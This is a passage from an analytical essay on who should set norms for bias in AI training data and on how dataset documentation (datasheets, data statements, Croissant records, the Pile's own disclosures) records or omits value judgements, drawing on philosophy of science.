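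Suppose a provider samples 1,000 articles from a newspaper's archive, and reviewers decide that 60 of them, or 6%, fall into the forbidden category. The provider must then leave out the entire archive, including unrelated material such as football results. The forbidden category includes pornography and incitement to ethnic hatred, which many data teams elsewhere also remove, but also material that officials consider harmful to the nation's honour. The provider would therefore have to leave out the whole archive even if the 60 articles exposed corruption in the government.

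| Rules | Norm they name | What they leave open | What they regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 10 | No unlawful discrimination; data representative of the people on whom the system is used | How representative is enough, and which gaps are justified | Data for high-risk systems |
| US order | Truthfulness and neutrality, with DEI as the named dogma | Which other judgements are ideological | Mainly the output of models that agencies buy |
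| China's Measures and standard | Truthful, accurate, objective and diverse data; no discrimination; core socialist values | What to do when an accurate text conflicts with official values | Data and output of public services |

China's 5% limit is the easiest of these rules to apply once someone has decided what to count, but it is also the most open to abuse. A precise rule is easier to enforce whether or not its purpose is good, so a government that wants to hide its critics' writing can do so more easily with a numerical limit than with the phrase "sufficiently representative".

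A developer who works in several countries can't simply defer to "the government". An employer in Europe may need a hiring program whose developer has added women's CVs to the training data to correct a bias. If the developer offers the same model to a US agency, Vought's memo suggests that the agency may ask about any modification made to comply with another government's regulations. The memo doesn't forbid such a change, but the agency could become suspicious of work that the developer was legally required to do in Europe.

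### Letting speakers choose the sources

BigScience, a research project that the AI company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, tried to give more people a say in training data. Its more than 1,000 researchers built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte text collection in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and used it to train the language model BLOOM.

The organisers of the BigScience project started with several of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to join. Any group of three or more fluent participants could then add another language if they agreed to select its sources and guide how the project processed them. Participants proposed websites, books, archives and existing datasets, partly at events held with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues,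 2022) reports that 62% of the text in the corpus came from sources that participants had chosen and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a dataset made from Common Crawl.

BigScience also used quality filters for a narrower purpose. It described good text as "written by humans for humans", so it used software to detect menus and spam, and people judged which sources were worth including. For OSCAR, fluent speakers helped set the filter cutoffs for their languages. A Swahili-speaking nurse, for example, could have proposed a clinic's website that an English-trained filter would have discarded, and explained why patients' informal spelling was not an error.

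But choosing sources is different from choosing a norm for bias. If participants added a newspaper's archive, the collection gained its contemptuous editorials along with its weather reports, and nobody had to decide whether the collection should match what newspapers printed or what readers believed. Speakers of the different languages didn't vote on the proportions either. English made up about 30% of the text, while all the Niger-Congo languages together, a family that includes Swahili and Yoruba, made up well under 1%. German, Japanese and Russian were not among the project's languages.

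### Who is invited and who decides

The participants in BigScience were mostly researchers with time to volunteer. Three people could take responsibility for a language with millions of speakers who had not elected them. People described in the texts, such as defendants in a news report, had no part in choosing the texts unless they happened to join the project.

Defenders of participation can reply that the volunteers contributed knowledge, whether or not they had authority. A fluent speaker can recognise a site full of machine-translated advertisements, which helps even speakers who would never have chosen that person to represent them. Most web datasets have no such volunteers, so three are an improvement. This is a good defence of asking speakers about spam and spelling, but it is weaker for questions such as whether to keep a religious site's writing on marriage, because speakers may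 know the same facts and still disagree.

Organisers could make participation more representative by choosing people at random, as courts do with juries, and paying them for their time. Suppose a bank's developer assembles 200 past applicants this way and asks whether to correct the bank's loan records for past discrimination. If they vote 120 to 80 in favour, the bank still applies to the other 80 a standard they voted against, but they had an equal vote and a chance to persuade the others. Applicants would have a better reason to accept this decision than one the data team simply announced.

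Before the vote, someone has to decide who counts as affected. The group could include only people who applied, or also people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and perhaps the savers whose money the bank lends. If the panel mirrors the population and the minority makes up 10% of it, the majority can outvote the people harmed by the discrimination 180 to 20. Giving the minority more seats or a veto would protect it, but someone must first judge that its interests deserve special protection. A process open to all volunteers has the opposite weakness, because a small, well-organised campaign could fill the meeting.

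Critics also object that organisers often make the final decisions. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make its project look fair without giving them real influence. A company might consult 200 applicants and then ignore what they say. One remedy is to specify in advance which of the participants' decisions will bind the organisers. BigScience did this to some extent by letting participants select sources, although its organisers still designed the project.

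Participation works best when the affected people are few enough to identify and the question is narrow. For example, patients with diabetes could help decide how to collect more eye scans from an under-represented group, because they would know why many people in that group miss appointments. For a general web dataset, the affected people include nearly everyone who writes online, the people they write about and the people assessed by models trained on it. No meeting could represent all of them, and most would not understand what they were voting on.

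### Whether the judgement has only moved

Someone who thinks only disclosure is legitimate has to explain why none of these authorities may set a norm. This is hard to do for Article 10, because if a legislature may forbid employers to discriminate, it may presumably also require developers to check hiring data for patterns that would lead to discrimination. A strict advocate of public justification could object that some reasonable people reject parts of discrimination law, but the same objection might rule out laws that force companies to disclose facts about their data.

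Advocates of disclosure can fairly reply that these options move the value judgement without removing it. Legislators decided which traits the law protects, the organisers of BigScience decided whom to invite, and a team that borrows a court's privacy rules decides which country's court to follow. But moving the decision to people with a better right to make it directly answers the complaint that the wrong people decide. A hospital that follows a discrimination law is not imposing its private opinion on patients the way it would if it invented the rule.

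The Chinese rules show why a government's authority over data needs limits. A state with the legal power to define acceptable data can use that power to suppress views that reasonable people hold. A data team that had to accept every government norm would have to regard a lawfully censored archive as unbiased. Elections, independent courts and a free press give people ways to contest bad norms, though they don't guarantee that the norms will be good.

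These alternatives are most useful for data with a definite purpose, such as hiring records or eye scans, and much less useful for text that might end up in any model. Article 10 applies to such text only when it goes into a high-risk system. The separate European requirement to publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training data sets no target for what the data should contain. Court rules deal with birth dates and slurs. Some laws prohibit treating nurses unequally, but none specifies how often a team's training text should call a nurse "she".

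## What dataset documentation records

Regardless of who should set such standards, a data team can report how often its text refers to a nurse as "she" and explain why. People usually call this transparency, but they use the word for at least four activities, and a team can do any one without the others.

### Four kinds of transparency

The team with 1,000 photographs of chief executives *releases* the data if it puts the photographs online for anyone to download. It *documents* the data if it writes that 150 photographs show women and that most come from American business magazines. It *traces their provenance* if it logs where each photograph came from and what happened to it afterwards, for example that photograph 417 came from a picture agency and that a program then cropped it. It *gives reasons* if it explains that it deleted 625 photographs of men to match the pool of qualified managers.

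The team could post a folder of pictures with no text. A company that refuses to share its photographs could publish an accurate description of them. The team could log the source of all 1,000 files without counting the women in them. A company could also publish an essay on why it wants 40% women while keeping everything else secret.

Real datasets also combine these activities unevenly. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares several large text collections. OpenAI never released WebText, the training data for its model GPT-2, but it published a list of the most common websites in it, and outsiders built an imitation called OpenWebText. The Pile's makers released their data, described its parts and explained why they had left some sources out. The Pile was later removed from its official home after a copyright complaint about a collection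 of books in it, but the description and explanation remained available. Desai and colleagues find that most pretraining datasets come with little information about how or why their makers chose the contents.

Computer files often show what someone did to a dataset, but software doesn't record why, so the reasons are easily lost. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) proposes that data teams borrow some habits from software engineers. Before collecting anything, a team would write down what the data are for and whom they might affect. It would then write a design document that justifies its plan and lists the alternatives it considered. During the work it would keep a diary, much as programmers leave comments in their code, the most useful of which explain the reasons for a decision. For the executive photographs, a log would show the 625 deletions, but only a design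 document would show that the team had also considered using equal numbers of men and women, and had rejected the idea because it would have left just 300 photographs.

### Datasheets

The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) set out in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. The sheet helps engineers choose between, for example, two capacitors that look the same in a textbook but can behave differently in a real circuit.

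A datasheet for a dataset has more than fifty questions in seven groups. The table gives one question from each group, slightly shortened, with invented answers for the library's 1,000 newspaper editorials from 1900.

| Group | Question | Answer for the editorials |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid? | A university paid the library to scan them for historians. |
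| Composition | Is it a sample, and does it represent the larger set? | It holds the papers the library happened to own, few of them from small towns. |
| Collection | Who collected the data, and did the people in them consent? | Library staff did. The writers were dead. |
| Processing | Did the team keep the raw data? | Yes. Software turned the scans into text, and the library kept the scans. |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Estimating what the public believed in 1900. |
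| Distribution | How can people get it, and on what terms? | As a free download. The copyright has expired. |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors? | A named librarian, once a year. |

Gebru and colleagues mainly want the questions to make data teams reflect on their assumptions and on the harm their data might do, and the answers to help users judge whether a dataset suits their task. They advise teams to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. For example, a team that reads the question about consent in advance can still ask people for permission, rather than only report afterwards that it didn't.

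This is also why they don't want anyone to automate the process. A program could fill in the number of photographs and the dates, and a language model could now write fluent answers to the other questions. Users would get a document, but the team would have skipped the reflection. This objection is weaker for the second aim, since a user who needs to know how many photographs show women has no reason to prefer a manual count.

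The researchers spent about two years revising the questions. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, and consulted lawyers. According to the published version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, the product teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these came up at the relevant stage of the work than when they had their own section. The researchers also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and replaced direct questions about obeying regulations with factual ones so that data teams wouldn't have to make legal judgements.

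A datasheet does not prove anything about a dataset. Gebru and colleagues say they don't intend it to verify what the data contain or to track provenance. If the library wrongly wrote in its datasheet that most of the editorials favoured votes for women, a reader would need the editorials to discover the error.

### Speakers, annotators and language

Datasheets have to suit every kind of data, from photographs to bank records. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) presents a form for language data alone. The form covers why the texts were chosen, which variety of a language they are in, and when, where and for whom they were produced. The variety should be specific, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California" rather than just "English". The form also covers the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers, who include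 anyone whose writing is in the data, and of the annotators, who label it.

One of their examples is a set of about 19,000 tweets that researchers had labelled for hate speech. The researchers found many of the tweets by searching for contentious terms, some of them suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show. The annotators included 1,065 crowd workers and 16 experts with a background in feminist and anti-racist activism. Of the experts, 13 were women and 15 were native speakers of Danish. These details, which the description "19,000 labelled tweets" omits, give someone who wants to moderate comments on a Nigerian news site reason to doubt that a model trained on these labels would work well there.

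Bender and Friedman also imagine a hospital in the American Midwest that detects disease outbreaks by scanning local tweets. The system works well, so a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it to scan tweets from Abuja. It misses real outbreaks there and leads doctors to order unnecessary tests. The cause is a small component that checks whether a tweet is in English. It was trained on carefully edited American and British text, so it discards most of Abuja's tweets as not English. With a data statement for that component, the hospital's staff could have seen the mismatch and asked for a different component before any patient was affected.

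Detailed facts about speakers can threaten their privacy. If a dataset has only three speakers of a rare dialect, giving their ages and occupations may identify them. Bender and Friedman suggest asking people's permission to publish such details, or giving ranges instead of exact figures.

### Labels, cards and machine-readable formats

Other formats are shorter or more numerical. A dataset nutrition label reports how often each value occurs and how values occur together, such as how many of the nurses in a dataset are women. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) treats labels as a complement to datasheets, and one of its cases shows why numbers need explanation. German Credit is a set of loan records that researchers often use to test methods for making algorithms fairer. Many papers compare its men and women, although existing documentation shows that nobody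 can reliably recover the borrowers' sex from the records. A label would still give a precise count of women. Data cards are short, structured summaries that can hold both figures and explanations.

Most of these documents are written for human readers, which makes it hard to search or compare thousands of datasets. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, stores the same kind of information in fixed fields that software can read. The *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) added fields for "responsible AI", including known biases, limitations, recommended uses and the demographics of annotators. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) describes a newer version that covers provenance and conditions of use. A file can record that a dataset derives from ImageNet, which program altered the pictures, and that only non-commercial researchers may use the result. It can also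 include a numerical fingerprint of each data file, so that users can check whether they have downloaded the version it describes.

MLCommons wants software to record as much of a dataset's history as possible. This can be reconciled with Gebru and colleagues' emphasis on reflection if programs log what happened and people explain why. Recording that a filter ran on 3 March with a cutoff of 0.8 requires no reflection, so a program can do it, but someone on the team has to explain why they wanted the filter.

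More than 800,000 datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face have Croissant records, according to the Open Data Institute (ODI). These records reveal little about bias by default, because the platform fills in only basic fields such as name, licence and file type, and a person has to add the rest. NeurIPS (2026) now requires authors submitting new datasets to its datasets track to complete eight of the responsible-AI fields, and may reject papers that leave them out. One field covers how the data were collected, filtered and labelled, including which people or programs did the work.

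The instructions in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for these fields, use "bias" in a neutral sense: biased data aren't necessarily wrong but reflect "a particular slice of the world". They ask authors to identify the slice. An author shouldn't write that a dataset "may contain demographic bias", because that is true of nearly every dataset about people. It is better to write that most annotators lived in the United States, Britain and Canada and had been to university, and that this affected their judgements of quality, because a reader can act on that information.

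### A football forum

An invented example shows how an added fact can change a decision. A data team copies an English football forum and publishes it with a one-line description: 3.9 million posts, free for commercial use. A company wants to train an abuse detector and is choosing between this dataset and one with 400,000 posts from a cricket forum, under the same licence. The company picks the football dataset because it is almost ten times as large.

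Now suppose the team had published a fuller record:

| Subject | What the fuller record says |
|---|---|
| Who posts | Men wrote 90% of the posts. Most members are under 35 and live in England. |
| Moderation | Before the team copied the forum, volunteers had deleted 120,000 abusive posts, usually within an hour. |
| Filtering | The team then used a toxicity classifier to delete another 92,000 posts. |
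| What remains | In a random check of 10,000 posts, readers found five abusive ones. |
| Unsuitable uses | Training abuse detectors, or studying the opinions of female fans. |

Five in 10,000 is 0.05%, so the 3.9 million posts contain only about 2,000 abusive ones. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of them. If, according to its record, the cricket forum has no moderators and 2% of its posts are abusive, it has about 8,000 examples of abuse, and the company should choose it even though it is much smaller. A second company, which wants a chatbot that talks politely about football, has good reason to use the football forum. It would also know that its chatbot will mostly learn how young men in England discuss the game.

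The first company could have found the shortage of abuse by reading a sample of the posts. But it could not have learned what the volunteers deleted, because a deleted post leaves no trace in the data, or most writers' ages, because few posts mention them. Releasing a dataset therefore doesn't replace documenting it, especially when the important facts are about what is missing from it.

### Lessons from archives

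Archivists have worked with incomplete collections for much longer than data teams have, and *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) argues that people in machine learning should learn from them. Gestapo officers, for example, burned their records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. A historian who knows this won't take a shortage of documents about a crime as evidence that the crime was rare, but a model trained on the surviving documents isn't given that context.

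The meaning of a label can also depend on when someone applied it. In the US census of 1860, according to Jo and Gebru, people could be recorded as White, Black or "Mulatto". By 1890 there were eight options, including "Quadroon" and "Octoroon", so the same person could be recorded differently in the two censuses. Without the dates and the lists of options, a user who combined the censuses might mistake a change in the categories for a change in the population.

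Documents lose meaning when separated from those around them. Desai and colleagues explain that archivists traditionally keep documents in their original order and record where they came from. On a football forum, "he should be locked up" might be a joke about a missed penalty or a serious comment about a player charged with assault, depending on the post above it. If the data team shuffles the posts, neither a reader nor a filter can distinguish the two.

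Archives also keep records of their own decisions. At the Hoover archives in California, a mission statement sets out the subjects to collect, and a more specific policy covers what to look for and where. Archivists then judge whether each group of documents is authentic, rare and relevant. Finally, staff go through individual folders or documents and may discard any that are private or irrelevant. Someone who can't find a letter there can ask whether it fell outside the mission, failed the archivists' assessment or contained private information. Jo and Gebru wrote in 2019 that such layers of review and record-keeping were unheard of in machine learning.

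Jo and Gebru try out these methods on WebText, OpenAI's collection of pages from upvoted Reddit links. In a 2013 survey, American Reddit users were more likely than other people to be male, young and urban. Jo and Gebru write a mission statement for WebText, which had none, explaining that the collection is for research, not commercial use, and that its makers made almost no attempt to shape the contents. Describing whom WebText leaves out leads them to write another mission statement, for a companion dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online. A team could gather this material from community archives and recorded interviews.

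Jo and Gebru acknowledge that careful selection is expensive and gives archivists a great deal of power, though they think several people reviewing each other's choices are safer than one engineer working alone. Nobody could assess billions of web documents this way, but a team that filters them may use only a few dozen rules and could explain each one. Archivists also select what they keep, often for a declared purpose such as documenting women's lives, so their example supports removing data with published reasons at least as much as it supports leaving data alone.

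### A record of what a team removed

Datasheets ask whether a team cleaned its data and kept the originals, and NeurIPS asks for the filtering steps. A user who wants to judge a removal needs somewhat more. For the football forum's toxicity filter, a good record might look like this:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Norm | A chatbot trained on these posts should not learn to insult people. We considered keeping the abuse for researchers, but most of our users build chatbots. |
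| Rule | We deleted every post that a toxicity classifier scored above the threshold. We give its name and version. |
| Threshold | 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 would have deleted 40,000 posts instead of 92,000. |
| Share removed | 2.3% of all posts: 2% of men's and 5% of women's. |
| Unfiltered version | Researchers can apply for access. We withhold threats and private addresses from everyone. |

The norm shows what the team was trying to achieve, so users with a different purpose can see that the filter may not suit them. The rule and the threshold let others repeat or change the work. If a team reports only "we removed toxic content", readers can't tell whether it deleted 40,000 posts or 400,000.

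The filter deleted 2% of men's posts (72,000 of 3.6 million) and 5% of women's (20,000 of 400,000), a difference that the total number of deletions does not show. Women's share of the forum's posts fell only from 10% to 9.7%, so a user who compared the two versions might think that the filter had treated everyone alike. If many of the women's deleted posts quoted insults they had received, the team has removed complaints about abuse along with the abuse, and a user may want those complaints back.

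To produce such figures, the team must know who belongs to which group. The forum's members might state their sex in their profiles, but most web pages don't identify their writers, and programs that estimate a writer's group can be wrong. The team should say whether its figures come from people's own statements or from a program's estimates, and give the program's error rate if known. For very small groups, the team may have to publish a range, for the same reason Bender and Friedman give for speakers of a rare dialect.

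Releasing the unfiltered version matters most to users who disagree with the norm. The team could also publish every post it may lawfully share, attach a toxicity score to each, and let users choose their own threshold. Where the law forbids release, as it may for private records or copyrighted books, the team can still publish the filter's code and the number of items removed. Even when release is lawful, the women insulted by other members may not want those posts to circulate again, which would be a good reason to limit access to approved researchers.

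## Whether documentation avoids value judgements

Even a careful record of what a data team removed takes judgement to write. Someone has to decide, for example, to report how many of a forum's deleted posts came from women but not how many came from pensioners. Critics of disclosure can therefore raise the parity objection, which is that disclosure has the same fault as removal. If a data team has no right to choose what a dataset should contain, it is hard to see why the team may choose which facts about it to disclose.

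Suppose a team has to describe the 1,000 photographs of chief executives, 150 of which show women. It could call women over-represented by comparing the photographs with actual executives, 10% of whom are women, or under-represented by comparing them with the pool of qualified managers or with equal numbers. Even if it wrote only "150 women", it would have chosen to count women rather than, say, people who use wheelchairs, and someone would have had to judge each person's gender from a picture.

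The objection is right that documentation involves value judgements, but these conflict with each other much less than the ones behind removal. Changing the photographs to suit one user makes them worse for another, but a document can compare the number of women with all three norms and also give the number of wheelchair users. Reporting one fact doesn't stop anyone from looking for others, as long as someone can still find them.

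### What the makers of the Pile counted

The Pile is a good test of the objection, because its makers favoured documentation and recorded much of what they did. EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, built it from 22 sources of text. Their paper, *The Pile*, explains that what counts as appropriate training data varies widely with how people use the model. They thought it best to "document rather than eliminate" troubling content, so that researchers could make informed decisions.

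"The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling" documents bias by measuring which words appear in the same sentence as words for groups of people. For gender, it calculates how much more often each adjective and adverb appears with "he" than with "she", then weights the difference by the square root of the word's frequency. "Military", "criminal" and "offensive" were strongly associated with "he", and "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" with "she".

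The weighting affects which words readers see, because the researchers published the top 15 words for each gender. Suppose "military" appears 10,000 times and its rates with "he" and "she" differ by 10 percentage points, while "bearded" appears 100 times and its rates differ by 80 points. "Military" scores 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 and "bearded" scores 0.8 × √100 = 8, so "military" ranks higher. Without the weighting, "bearded" would rank higher. The researchers also left out "they" to avoid having to separate its singular use from its plural one, so the results don't cover people who go by "they".

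For religion, the researchers found that "radical" often appeared with "Muslim" and "rational" with "atheist". They also ranked six terms by how positive the surrounding words were, and "Buddhist" scored highest and "Jew" lowest. The ranking doesn't include "Sikh".

For race, Gao and colleagues searched for phrases such as "black man", since "black" alone often has nothing to do with race. The words most associated with Black people included "unarmed", "criminal" and "scary", and the surrounding words scored as more negative than for any other group. But every racial group had a negative score, and they think this may be because news reports use such phrases to describe suspects. An article condemning the police for shooting an unarmed Black man might lower the score as much as an article insulting him, so the score is a poor measure of how racist the text is.

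The dataset's official documentation reflects choices too. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answer the standard datasheet questions. For several sources, they confirm that the texts discuss race, gender, ability, nation of origin, religion and sexual orientation, a list that omits social class. Asked whether the data might be offensive, they answer "probably" for 20 of the 22 sources and "probably not" for the other two, which contain computer code and mathematics problems. They answer "not applicable" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, although the Pile includes the emails of employees at the energy company Enron and all of English Wikipedia, including its biographies. That answer is simply a mistake, which readers can recognise because the same document lists the sources.

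### What they left out

Gao and colleagues did not document everything troubling they came across. In an appendix, they list three sources they rejected for reasons other than small size or too little useful English.

The US Congressional Record contains the debates of Congress since 1800. The researchers write that it reflects the biases of the political class over two centuries, including support for segregation and hostility to foreigners. They found a large quantity of "extremely racist content" and judged it inappropriate for a dataset meant for general-purpose models.

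The researchers who built the Pile left out fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters, only because other text was easier to get. They had already downloaded and processed the stories on Literotica, a website for short erotic fiction, but dropped them for three reasons. Without fan fiction, Literotica would have been the Pile's only source of short fiction, which would probably have biased models trained on the dataset. Literotica also needed more investigation and care than the researchers had spent on other sources, and its stories contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes.

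The first of those reasons shows how one choice can affect another. If the Pile had included hundreds of gigabytes of fan fiction, the erotic stories would have been only part of its short fiction. The researchers dropped the fan fiction for convenience, which made the erotica a more serious source of bias, and nobody could have worked out this connection from the finished dataset.

The researchers' decision to leave out the Congressional Record is harder to reconcile with their general policy. They cite the Pile's general purpose as a reason both to keep troubling content and to leave out the Record. They give no rule for how much racist content justifies excluding a source, and they kept millions of court opinions and a large sample of the web, which must also contain some. Leaving out the whole Record also excluded speeches by people who fought slavery and segregation. The Record gives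 dates and speakers, so the team could have kept only recent decades, or kept everything and labelled the older debates.

The exclusions show that a team that documents its data must still decide what to include, and Gao and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They mention the exclusions in a footnote to their statement of the policy, and admit to "a number of editorial decisions", made because they couldn't yet rely on being able to train models on racist text without the models reproducing its views. Their policy makes sense as a presumption in favour of keeping and describing data, which a strong enough reason can override. The exclusion of the Record shows that the presumption has a limit, but not where the limit should be. The exclusion is also easy to undo, because the US government publishes the Record and EleutherAI published the code for building other versions of the Pile.

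EleutherAI's later work combines removal and disclosure more openly. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes the group's plans for the Common Pile, a successor to the Pile that also consists of many separate collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports how much of each source the filters removed. Filters for language, quality, length and toxicity cut one collection of openly licensed web pages from 51.1 million documents to 6.9 million. Filtering removed only six of the 1,412 documents from the Public Domain Review, an online journal.

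### What documents leave out

Most datasets come with much less explanation than the Pile. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, read 114 publications about 113 image and video datasets and coded them for 95 variables. They also studied the language the makers used to praise their data. They conclude that the field of computer vision favours four values at the expense of four others.

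| Favoured | Passed over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Of 63 publications that used human labellers, 4 report whether anyone paid them. |
| Universality | Context | Makers call their data comprehensive but rarely discuss which countries the pictures come from. |
| Impartiality | Openness about one's own standpoint | Of the same 63 publications, 5 describe the labellers' demographics. |
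| Work on models | Work on data | Of 69 web addresses given for datasets, 23 no longer worked. |

The paper on PASCAL VOC, a well-known collection of photographs, describes it as very "unbiased" because computer vision researchers had neither taken nor chosen the pictures. That removes one source of bias, but people who post their photographs online don't represent humanity as a whole either. A paper on a collection of faces before and after plastic surgery says that privacy made such pictures extremely difficult to get, so the researchers copied them from the web. They disclosed this, but they treated other people's wish for privacy as a practical obstacle.

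Scheuerman and colleagues argue that if a team publishes facts without stating its values, the dataset seems to offer a "view from nowhere". They recommend that teams describe their own backgrounds and perspectives, and state which uses of the data they refuse to condone. They infer which values teams neglect largely from what papers leave out, and they acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. A team might also omit its labellers' pay only because a conference limits the length of papers. But even when a page limit explains an omission, a reader who needs to know who labelled the pictures still lacks that information.

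Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, want to change the questions that teams answer when they document a dataset. Datasheets include a question about whether the dataset identifies groups by traits such as race, and a team can answer it by listing the racial categories. Miceli and colleagues object that such a list doesn't show who drew up the categories or how workers matched people to them, and that it may make the categories seem natural. They want teams to also record working conditions and who had the power to decide.

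Researchers interviewed people who label data in Argentina and Venezuela. In Argentina the pay was about $1.80 an hour. One Venezuelan worker was a retired woman whose monthly pension was worth $1. These workers follow clients' instructions, and those who find work through online platforms risk a ban if they don't. Suppose a client tells workers to sort faces into three races, and many faces fit none of them. A datasheet that gives only the workers' ages and nationalities would lead readers to blame the workers for the resulting labels, when the client's instructions caused the problem.

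Miceli and colleagues strengthen the parity objection by showing that the standard questions direct attention to some causes of bias and away from others. But they propose fuller documentation. A team could easily report what it paid and who wrote the instructions, but it may not want to, because companies often treat such facts as secrets. Workers who fear losing their jobs are also unlikely to use a datasheet to criticise the client.

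### Whether anyone can undo the choice

One objection is that documentation involves value judgements just as deletion does. The best reply is that people can challenge and reverse a judgement they know about, while deleted data may be gone for good. Anyone with a copy of the Pile who dislikes the decision to count only "he" and "she" can count "they" as well. A user who receives 375 photographs of executives without knowing that the team deleted 625 others can't object to the deletion or undo it.

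A decision about what to record can also be irreversible, because unrecorded facts can be as hard to recover as deleted data. If a team didn't note who labelled its photographs in 2009, it may be impossible to find out now. Of the 63 publications that used human labellers, 58 didn't report the labellers' demographics, and for many of those datasets probably nobody ever will.

Removal can also be reversible. OpenWebText2, one source in the Pile, is a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao and colleagues produced a filtered version with 17.1 million documents and a raw version with 69.5 million. A user with both versions can see what the filtering removed, put some of it back or design a different filter. That user can challenge the choice to filter as easily as any choice about what to document.

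Even the raw version was selected. The researchers discarded links whose combined score from Reddit users was below 3 before downloading any pages, so pages that Reddit users ignored are in neither version. Releasing the "unfiltered" source lets people using the data undo only the choices made after that point, so the team should say at what stage its raw data begin.

When a team releases both filtered and raw versions of a dataset, many people will use whichever is ready to train on, so the team still influences them through the version it recommends, whichever that is. Anyone who wants to undo the filtering also has to do so before training. If a company has already trained a hiring model on the filtered text, restoring the removed text to the dataset won't help an applicant until someone retrains the model.

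### Material that nobody may share

A team can't always release the original data. In most countries it is a crime to distribute sexual images of children, so a team that finds such images in its data has to delete them rather than release them with a warning. Deleting them is right, even though users will never be able to reverse it. The team can report how it searched and how many images it found, but it shouldn't publish the web addresses, because that would help people find the images. Readers therefore have to trust the team's figures, or those of an official body with the authority to check them.

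Copyright is more complicated because the law varies by country. Books3, a collection that makes up about 12% of the Pile by weight, consists almost entirely of copyrighted books. Biderman and colleagues disclose this and argue that US law allows the use of such books. They add that users in other countries can use EleutherAI's code to build a version without Books3. But the team lacked the information to identify every copyrighted text in the other sources, so users could only remove whole sources. The documentation remained available after the Pile was removed from its official host, but people still had no lawful way to get Books3 through it.

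Even a policy of using only lawful text requires choosing which country's law to apply. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, EleutherAI focused on books whose copyright had expired in the United States for the Common Pile, because a book's copyright status is harder to establish internationally.

The argument from reversibility gives a team a strong reason to keep and share the original data when it lawfully can, and to record what it deleted when it can't. Given these cases, though, the argument doesn't show that the team should never delete anything.

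### Openness about values in science

Philosophers of science have a similar debate about researchers who advise governments. In 2013, 18 scientists criticised the reasoning in a preliminary European Commission report on endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones), and more than 70 researchers responded (Pelley 2014, in *Science and Policy*).

Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argue that it is unrealistic to keep value judgements out of research that bears on policy. Scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a chemical dangerous. If they demand a lot, they will miss some harmful chemicals, and if they demand little, they will condemn some harmless ones. Elliott and Resnik therefore want researchers to declare their values and interests. In *Transparency of Values in Science* (2014), their reply to a critic,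 they agree that the evidence is the same whatever people value, but add that someone still has to interpret and weigh it.

Declaring one's values is only a start. Elliott writes in *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* that, ideally, others should be able to understand how the results would have changed if the researchers had made important judgements differently. The Pile's makers came close to this with their filter for web pages. They published the share of pages it would keep at nine levels of strictness, from 59% at the loosest to 6% at the strictest, and explained that they chose a level that keeps 24% because it gave them the amount of text they needed. These figures show how much text another level would have kept, but not whose text it would have been.

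Other philosophers think that openness is not enough. In *Democratic Values* (2021), Andrew Schroeder argues that when scientists declare their values, this mainly helps people who share them. Everyone else learns that the conclusion depends on values they reject, but usually can't work out what it would have been under their own. Schroeder wants scientists to use the public's values when these differ from their own. Disclosure leaves less of a problem when a dataset's makers also release the original photographs, because a company that wants equal numbers of men and women can make its own selection. The problem is worse if the company gets only the filtered photographs and a note that the team wanted 40% women.

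Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness may also damage trust that scientists deserve. Many people have a mistaken idea of how good science works, so when they see how scientists really work, they may wrongly conclude that something is amiss. *Values in environmental research* notes that people have often associated scientific objectivity with keeping out social and political values. They may expect the same of a dataset. If one team admits that its filter deleted 5% of women's posts and 2% of men's, a customer might choose a competitor that never checked. That would penalize the team for its honesty, but it is a better reason to require every team to publish such figures than to let them all stay silent.

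C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) describes a different drawback of transparency. Experts who must explain themselves to outsiders come under pressure to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, even when their best reasons depend on long experience. A fluent speaker may recognise that a slur is affectionate in one post and cruel in another, without being able to state a rule. A team that has to publish its rule might replace such judgements with a list of banned words, which anyone can understand but which deletes both posts. Nguyen accepts that transparency also helps to expose bias and corruption. A data team could reduce the pressure on experts by publishing a sample of the speaker's decisions instead of a rule.

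### Giving reasons instead of records

Two of the philosophers who devised the eye test have since argued that, for algorithms that recommend decisions to people (rather than for datasets), justification serves the aims of transparency better than transparency itself does. Transparency shows people how an algorithm reached its recommendation, while justification helps them understand why the recommendation is correct, even if the algorithm reached it in some other way.

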